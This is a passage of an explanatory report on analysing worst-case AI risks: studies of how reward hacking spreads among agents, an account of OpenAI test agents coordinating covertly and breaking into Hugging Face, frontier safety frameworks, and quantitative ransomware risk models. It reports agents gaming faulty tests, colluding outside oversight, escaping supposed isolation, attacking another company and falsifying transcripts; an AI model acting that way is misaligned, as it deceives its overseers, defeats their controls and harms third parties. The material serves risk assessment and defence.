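### How cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides better evidence on how agents influence one another. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six commercial models, and recorded the design and predictions for each experiment before running it.

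Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty, so a correct solution would always fail. The instructions forbade cheating and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the fault, while a cheating agent wrote code to produce the wrong answer that the test expected. In some experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' code, usually marked "accepted" or "rejected".

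| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record. It showed the 172 agents that later saw it a method that worked, and 59 of them cheated anyway.

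In teams whose record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round without having seen any example. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents not given it.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of the others who cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. That comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments with labels, because Vaid didn't randomly choose which agents would have cheating neighbours after the first round. Neighbours may have cheated together partly because they faced the same problem.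 When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Warnings helped if they came early. After an honest teammate posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't label the cheat, compared with 82% when the record had already marked it as accepted.

Most of these results come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Models differ greatly, so a company should test its own models on its own tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

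Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem. No one planted a cheat in a case at Google DeepMind. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, agents working on mathematical proofs shared a library that automatically stored every proof the checker accepted. One agent found a flaw in the checker, and other agents found its fraudulent proofs in the library while looking for useful techniques. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

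### Why multiplying failure rates goes wrong

These results are bad news for a common way of estimating risk. Suppose three of the retailer's agents must approve a large refund, and each takes a forbidden shortcut 7% of the time when it works alone. If they fail independently, the chance that all three take it on the same claim is:

0.07 × 0.07 × 0.07 ≈ 0.0003

That is about 1 in 2,900. Now suppose the agents decide in turn, each can see that the system accepted the previous agent's shortcut, and they copy it as often as Vaid's agents did:

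0.07 × 0.94 × 0.94 ≈ 0.06

The chance is now about 1 in 16, so the second and third approvals barely reduce the risk. If a reviewer rejects each shortcut but leaves it where the next agent can see it, the chance is about 1 in 124 at a copying rate of 34%.

The 7% and 94% figures come from a different task, so the retailer shouldn't use them for refunds. But it should stop using one failure rate per agent and measure how often an agent fails *after seeing another agent fail*. The team can do this by planting an approved false claim in the shared record. Several agents can still be better than one. Reid and colleagues note that voting can correct individual errors, but the agents have to reach their answers separately.

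### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities with some of its usual safeguards turned off. The test involved tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, that were supposed to have no contact with one another or the internet.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated through a shared service that OpenAI provided for installing software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Some agents took charge and assigned work, while others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

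The agents seem to have attacked another company mainly to learn how the test was scored. Many had already obtained an answer by cheating, but expected the scoring program to check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the attack was unnecessary.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows how much the choice of tasks contributed. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, and the agents rarely gave up.

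Several people saw warning signs. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to agents communicating through the shared service, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. After the service failed in early July, OpenAI repaired it, which also erased the messages. The leaders handling the problem didn't understand the message board's significance. Testing resumed on 7 July, the agents had a new board by the next day, and the main attack ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July.

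METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on AI tools to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. They found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as trials. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its own graders and monitors read. The details may therefore change, but both accounts agree on the main events.

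### Would a worst-case review have found it?

Several of the methods already described could have produced an entry that named part of this failure:

| Method | Possible entry | Who could have supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Premortem | "Our test has harmed another company. How?" The agents have been leaving one another messages | The team that saw the message board in May |
| FMEA | The software service carries messages between agents | Anyone who asked what agents could write there |
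| FMEA | A task has no solution, and the agent keeps looking for one | The creators of the test, who say some tasks may be impossible |
| STPA | Staff let the run continue while agents are communicating outside the test | The staff on call on 27 June |
| STPA | Staff restart the test before they know whether agents can still communicate | The leaders who approved the restart |

The premortem would have worked only if someone had invited the team from May. The FMEA rows might have got low ratings, since an impossible task seems to waste only computing time and a note left in a software store looks harmless. FMEA is poor at combining such rows. The STPA entries seem the most useful because they concern two decisions that people made, and each depended on information that hadn't reached the right person.

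The Gradient Institute's method could have misled a team here. These were nominally separate agents doing separate tasks, so the team would have matched them to the single-agent arrangement and looked mainly for unreliable work. The method also needs a step in which the team asks what arrangement the agents could create for themselves.

This analysis is much easier to write after the event. Anderson argues that nobody should call the incident unanticipated, because researchers had warned in 2025 that groups of agents might collude. But nobody would know from such a general warning to check a software store. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators admits to reading reports that agents were leaving each other notes and thinking the reports might be a garbled account of something ordinary.

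A method also deserves little credit for an entry that would have been one of 500 equally worrying ones. A stricter test is whether the entry would have changed a decision before 8 July. The row about the software service might have passed, because giving each agent a separate copy is an obvious remedy. "Agents may cooperate in unexpected ways" was true but would not have passed. In a fair trial, teams would analyse a system that is running now, seal their predictions and compare them with what happens.

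### What to add to the review

A company that already has a worksheet for each agent needs four additions for the group.

**Shared models and vendors.** The inventory should show which agents use the same model, version, vendor, instructions and memory. The retailer can then give every agent the same 50 false claims and count how many fool all of them. Anderson recommends that any AI monitoring the agents use a different model from theirs, ideally one from a different family.

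**Communication paths.** The team should list every place where one agent can write and another can read, including places that nobody intended for messages. At the retailer, these include the notes field on an order, the customer's file and any shared folder. An engineer can check the list by using one agent's account to leave a harmless marker in each place, then seeing which other agents can read it. The team should also decide what agents may learn from one another. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Deleting rejected shortcuts from the shared record might also help, but nobody has tested that.

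**The largest group that can act together** consists of all the agents that share a path, a password or a model, however small their official teams are. Suppose the retailer runs 20 copies of its payment agent at Christmas and gives each one a daily cap of $180,000. Together they can pay out $3.6 million in a day, which is more than the company's reserve. The cap has to apply to their combined payments, and the team should rate severity for all 20 copies together.

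**Stopping all the agents at once.** OpenAI is building tools that can halt every evaluation of a given type across the company. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A 30-minute wait would be too long for the retailer. If 20 agents each repeated a $900 refund every 30 seconds with no cap, they would pay out $1.08 million in that time. The switch that stops one refund agent should therefore stop all 20 at once and make the shared records read-only.

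Before a restart, somebody also has to check what the agents left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model regained control of the software service using material that earlier agents had stored there. The retailer's next drill should therefore include clearing the shared records. It should also measure how long the last of the 20 agents takes to stop.

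## How frontier AI developers analyse their worst cases

The retailer can list what its refund agents are able to do because it gave them their tools. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, can't know which tools their models will have or what each of their millions of users wants. They also have to consider much larger losses, such as an epidemic or a wave of attacks on power stations. So they start with a few catastrophes and ask what a model would need to be able to do to make one likely, rather than going through the system part by part.

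A developer may truthfully report that its model can't help anyone build a weapon, but a company that buys the model can't treat that as evidence about whether the model will issue the same refund twice.

### From a catastrophe to a threshold

Sixteen developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and many have since published documents called frontier safety frameworks. Most of these follow roughly the same sequence:

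1. The developer names a few catastrophic outcomes, usually involving biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or an AI system that escapes human control.
2. For each outcome, it sets a capability threshold, which describes what a model could do that would make the outcome much easier to bring about.
3. It tests new models for that capability, using benchmarks, simulated attacks and experiments on how much a model helps people.
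4. If a model crosses the threshold, the developer adds the safeguards that the framework prescribes, such as tighter security, or delays the release.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared the thresholds for cyberattacks in versions of the frameworks from 2025 and earlier. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

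| Framework | What a model must do to cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | High: remove a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 | Greatly improve or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
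| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

OpenAI's thresholds mostly describe what a model can do by itself, while Google DeepMind's threshold describes the harm that a model's help would add. Google DeepMind's threshold is therefore closer to a measure of risk, but it gives no figure for "severe". A model that made skilled hackers twice as fast but couldn't complete an attack alone might cross one company's threshold but not another's. Developers revise these documents often, so the 2025 wording may no longer apply.

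Other developers varied even more. Magic, a start-up, was one of the few to use numbers, and one of its thresholds was a tenfold cut in what an expert attacker would have to spend to find new zero-day vulnerabilities. Meta started from outcomes, such as an automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network, and worked back to the capabilities an attacker would need. xAI had no cyber threshold and relied on a "basic refusal policy". Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged cyber risk but set no threshold for it.

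### A decision about biological weapons

By late 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with existing weapons and a higher one for help with new ones. According to its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic was already treating that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it released a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it judged had not reached the higher one.

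Nobody can test this directly, because asking people to create a new weapon would be dangerous. Developers have to use substitutes, such as harmless laboratory tasks or questions about one stage of the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) is one of the better public experiments of this kind. In a real laboratory, 153 novices attempted a core set of biology tasks, and help from AI models made no significant difference to how many completed them. The result is reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models, but it is weak evidence about what a trained biologist could do with Mythos 5.2, which is closer to the question Anthropic had to answer.

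The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's judgement, but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. This is a serious problem for any framework of this kind, because the safeguards depend on the developer noticing that a model has crossed a threshold. Scores will approach the threshold over several models if ability rises gradually, but after a sudden jump, the first model to cross it may look much like the previous one on tests that measure the wrong thing.

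Even if the judgement had been wrong, Mythos 5.2 would still have had some protection. Anthropic released the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5.2, with strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, and organisations have to apply for Mythos itself. But the applicants include biomedical researchers, who are among the people most able to misuse it, so this protection depends heavily on how well Anthropic checks them.

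### Why a capability is not a risk

Touzet and colleagues object that capability scores are only an input to a risk estimate. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) add in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that a developer can't know how much its safeguards reduce a risk, or whether they are sufficient, if it hasn't measured the risk. They also object that frameworks tend to treat each capability separately, although an attacker usually needs several.

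Gains in separate abilities multiply when an attack requires all of them. Suppose an attack has two independent steps, and an attacker without AI has a 20% chance of completing each. The attack then succeeds 4% of the time. If a model raises the chance of completing each step to 40%, the attack succeeds 16% of the time. Success is four times as likely, even though the model's ability at each step might still be below its threshold.

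Risk also depends on who uses the model and how well the targets defend themselves. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skill who used an AI coding agent in 2025 to extort 17 organisations in a month, with demands of up to $500,000. A test of the agent's hacking ability would not have measured how many such criminals there were or how many companies were vulnerable.

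Still, critics can underrate the advantages of thresholds. A developer can test a capability before release, but it can observe the harm only afterwards. It can also act on a threshold without estimating how many terrorists would try to make a weapon, which nobody knows. Acting on the capability alone makes sense if the outcome is bad enough and the safeguard is affordable. It works less well when the safeguard is expensive, because the developer then needs some idea of how much the safeguard would reduce the risk.

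### Joining scenarios to estimates

SaferAI, the research organisation behind Touzet and colleagues' paper, wants developers to combine building scenarios that trace each step from a hazard to a harm with estimating how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would do. When different people do these jobs separately, the estimators tend to measure whatever is easiest to measure, and the scenario writers produce scenarios that nobody can compare.

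Their comparison with five other industries supports a second combination, of fixed guarantees and probability estimates. A fixed guarantee shows that a system meets a precise safety requirement in a specified situation. A probability estimate covers a wider range of situations but leaves some chance of failure in each.

Developers find it hard to guarantee how advanced AI will behave because they produce a model by adjusting billions of numbers to fit data, and have no blueprint that explains its behaviour. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into provably safe AI systems.

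In the meantime, some guarantees can come from outside the model, as with the retailer's cap on refunds. A model on a computer with no network connection can't attack another company over the internet, but somebody has to check that the computer is disconnected. OpenAI believed its test agents were isolated when they broke into Hugging Face.

Touzet and colleagues also suggest that developers model the risks, independent experts audit those risk models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. The paper leaves the limits to policymakers, since how much risk a society should accept isn't a technical question.

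### A ransomware attack in numbers

SaferAI has tried its method on nine kinds of cyberattack. Murray and colleagues describe one of them, a ransomware attack, in full. In this scenario, a group of about ten criminals with roughly $1 million breaks into a firm of 75 to 250 employees through software the firm hasn't updated. They copy its data, encrypt its files and demand about $100,000.

The team first estimated the risk without useful help from AI. To find the number of such groups, it started with about 700 criminal partners of ransomware services and narrowed them down:

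- About 200 are groups of the right size.
- 40% of those attack firms of this size, which leaves 80.
- 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, which leaves 32.
- 29% of those get in through a software flaw, which leaves about 10.

The plausible range is 1 to 40 groups. The team made three rough estimates of how many attempts each group makes in a year: 150 based on the group's working time, 350 based on past successes, and 400 based on the income needed to keep the members motivated. The team chose 200, with a range of 75 to 500.

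An attack then has to get through a series of steps. The table gives the chance of completing each step if the earlier ones succeeded.

| Step | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break in through the flaw | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Run harmful code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gain an administrator's powers | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Find the important systems and files | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spread to other computers | 50% | 65% | 80% |
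| Gather valuable data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Keep control from outside | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Copy the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypt the files | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Get the firm to pay | 15% | 30% | 50% |

Multiplying the most likely values for the first nine steps gives the chance that the technical part of the attack succeeds:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.064

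About 30% of those victims pay, so roughly 1.9% of attempts end in a ransom payment. Ten groups making 200 attempts each would collect about 38 ransoms a year, worth $3.8 million in total.

This is a shortcut. The team itself used Monte Carlo simulation, which gives a spread of possible results. The spread matters because the ranges are wide. The chance of success would be about 0.1% if all nine technical steps were at their low values and about 43% if all were at their high values. Neither extreme is likely if the errors are unrelated, but a single mistaken belief about how well small firms defend themselves could make many of the estimates wrong in the same direction.

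Readers can also use these numbers to find mistakes. The figures imply that each group earns about four ransoms a year, but when the team estimated how many attempts a group would make, it assumed that members would want about 12 ransoms a year to stay motivated. These two numbers are hard to reconcile. The team first estimated 400 attempts, using a 10% chance of technical success, which is higher than the table implies, and then settled on 200.

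### What AI adds to the attack

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert considered a series of increasingly difficult hacking tasks. For each task, the expert imagined an AI model that could reliably do that task but nothing harder, and estimated how each part of the attack would change. Under the IDEA protocol, each expert had to make about 50 estimates in each of two rounds.

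The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of completing a step. Some answers suggest the experts found the task difficult. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the estimate for attackers without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

The team also asked a language model to play five different security experts. Its estimates of the chances of success were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The nine human experts expected a much larger total increase in risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

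That gap affects the other eight scenarios, because only simulated experts estimated AI's effect there. In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 raised the estimated risk. In the other two, espionage by a state and ransomware against large firms, it seemed to lower the risk. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would sometimes mislead skilled attackers, which is possible, but part of the apparent drop in risk came from the ranges they gave.

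A simplified example shows how this can happen. The team's formula for the average of a quantity gives the most likely value four times the weight of either end of the range. For a range of 1 to 40 groups, with 10 most likely, the average is:

(1 + 4 × 10 + 40) ÷ 6 = 13.5

If a simulated expert still thinks 10 attackers is the most likely number but gives a range of 5 to 15, the average falls to 10, which lowers the estimate by a quarter.

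In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues report a small test of whether expert review catches bad figures. They falsified 3 of 12 probabilities, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is limited evidence because there was only one reviewer, who knew that some figures might be false. When the team raised the chance of running harmful code from 50% to 85%, the reviewer called the range "a little high" and suggested 60%. A reviewer who had not been warned might have accepted the higher figure.

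### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of events in which arrows show which events influence others. Each event has a probability that depends on the events pointing to it, and when new evidence arrives, the analyst can update every related probability. SaferAI stores its scenarios in simple Bayesian networks. Jackson and colleagues, who work on thresholds at the University of California, Berkeley, also use these networks, but they want to represent the whole situation around a threat, including the defences, and estimate whether it has crossed a limit. Their case study is phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving away information or access.

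A network is particularly useful for showing when two pieces of evidence are really one. Take an invented case in which a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. A test detects the ability 80% of the time when it is there, and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when it isn't. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability falls to:

(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%

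If a second, independent test of the same quality also finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.5%. If the second test instead uses the same prompts and always gives the same result as the first, the chance stays at 2.3%. Murray and colleagues warn that if testers fail to bring out a model's abilities, or the model deliberately underperforms, every risk estimate based on the tests will be too low.

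*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches. Scenarios follow an attack closely, so they help a defender find the step where a safeguard would help most. A network built around a threshold is better suited to deciding whether the overall risk is too high, and it can include defences directly. But a standard network can't contain loops, so it is poorly suited to modelling attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other. It also needs many more probabilities as it grows. A yes-or-no event with three yes-or-no causes may need eight, and one with ten may need 1,024.

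The paper doesn't recommend one model over the others. It draws on a workshop where 22 experts discussed open questions. Many of them expected organisations to use several models for different questions, as weather forecasters do, and to learn from where the models disagree. That seems sensible, provided the models' figures don't all come from the same nine experts.

### Whether such uncertain figures can guide decisions

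There is a strong case against using these estimates. The AI catastrophes that worry people most haven't happened, so models of them can't be checked against past events the way flood models can. Participants at the workshop warned that a detailed model with poor data can look more accurate than it is. They also thought that many models give a lower bound on risk, because they cover only some of the possible scenarios. A lower bound can't show that something is safe. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at present.

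Even the basic data can be hard to believe. The team found a source that reported about 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. If about 3,000 people were responsible, each would have made roughly 160,000 attempts that year. The figure may include every scan or email as a separate attempt, which would make it useless for this purpose.

Murray and colleagues reply that refusing to give numbers hides the uncertainty without removing it, because people can interpret words such as "significant" as they like. Critics can point to the exact figure in a published estimate that seems wrong, and later evidence can show that it was. If a model predicts that damage will rise tenfold and it doesn't change, somebody has to explain why.

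Some decisions need much less precision than others. In the ransomware example, suppose one safeguard would halve the chance of a break-in, from 60% to 30%, and another would cut the share of victims who pay from 30% to 20%. The first would prevent half of the ransom payments and the second would prevent a third, so the first is better whether there is one criminal group or 40.

Suppose a regulator has set a limit of $10 million a year in ransoms. With one group making 75 attempts, the most likely step values give a total of about $140,000, well under the limit. With 40 groups making 500 attempts each, the total is about $38 million, well over it. The same risk model that can be used to choose between two safeguards therefore can't be used to judge whether the risk is acceptable. Developers could use these estimates now to decide what to fix or test next, but should not use them to show that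 an AI model is safe enough to release.

### What the law requires

Four sets of rules are most relevant to these analyses, and two were in force by early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | In force | Developers of the most advanced models assess and reduce systemic risks. Companies that sign the code also agree to model those risks |
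| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Large developers have duties similar to those in California and New York, and must also have an independent audit every year |

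*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) gives the state timetables, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes the Illinois audits. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, a small sum for one with revenue of $500 million or more.

The European code goes furthest on method. Its Measure 3.3 covers systemic risk modelling, and Murray and colleagues list the risks as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signing the code is voluntary, although the Act is binding. The code calls for "state of the art" methods but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, doesn't define them, and experts haven't agreed on what they are. A company could plausibly claim to comply whether it runs a detailed simulation or writes a few well-argued scenarios.

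California's law is more specific about the size of the loss, defining a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. That gives developers a definite outcome to work back from, but the law doesn't set a probability above which a company has to act.

The Illinois audits could add an independent check on what companies publish. An auditor can fairly easily confirm that a developer ran the tests it promised, but judging whether a threshold is in the right place is much harder without an agreed method. The workshop participants also thought that an organisation that advises a developer on its risk model should not later audit it. This separation may be difficult to arrange because few people understand both advanced AI and subjects such as biological weapons, and many of them already work for or advise the developers.
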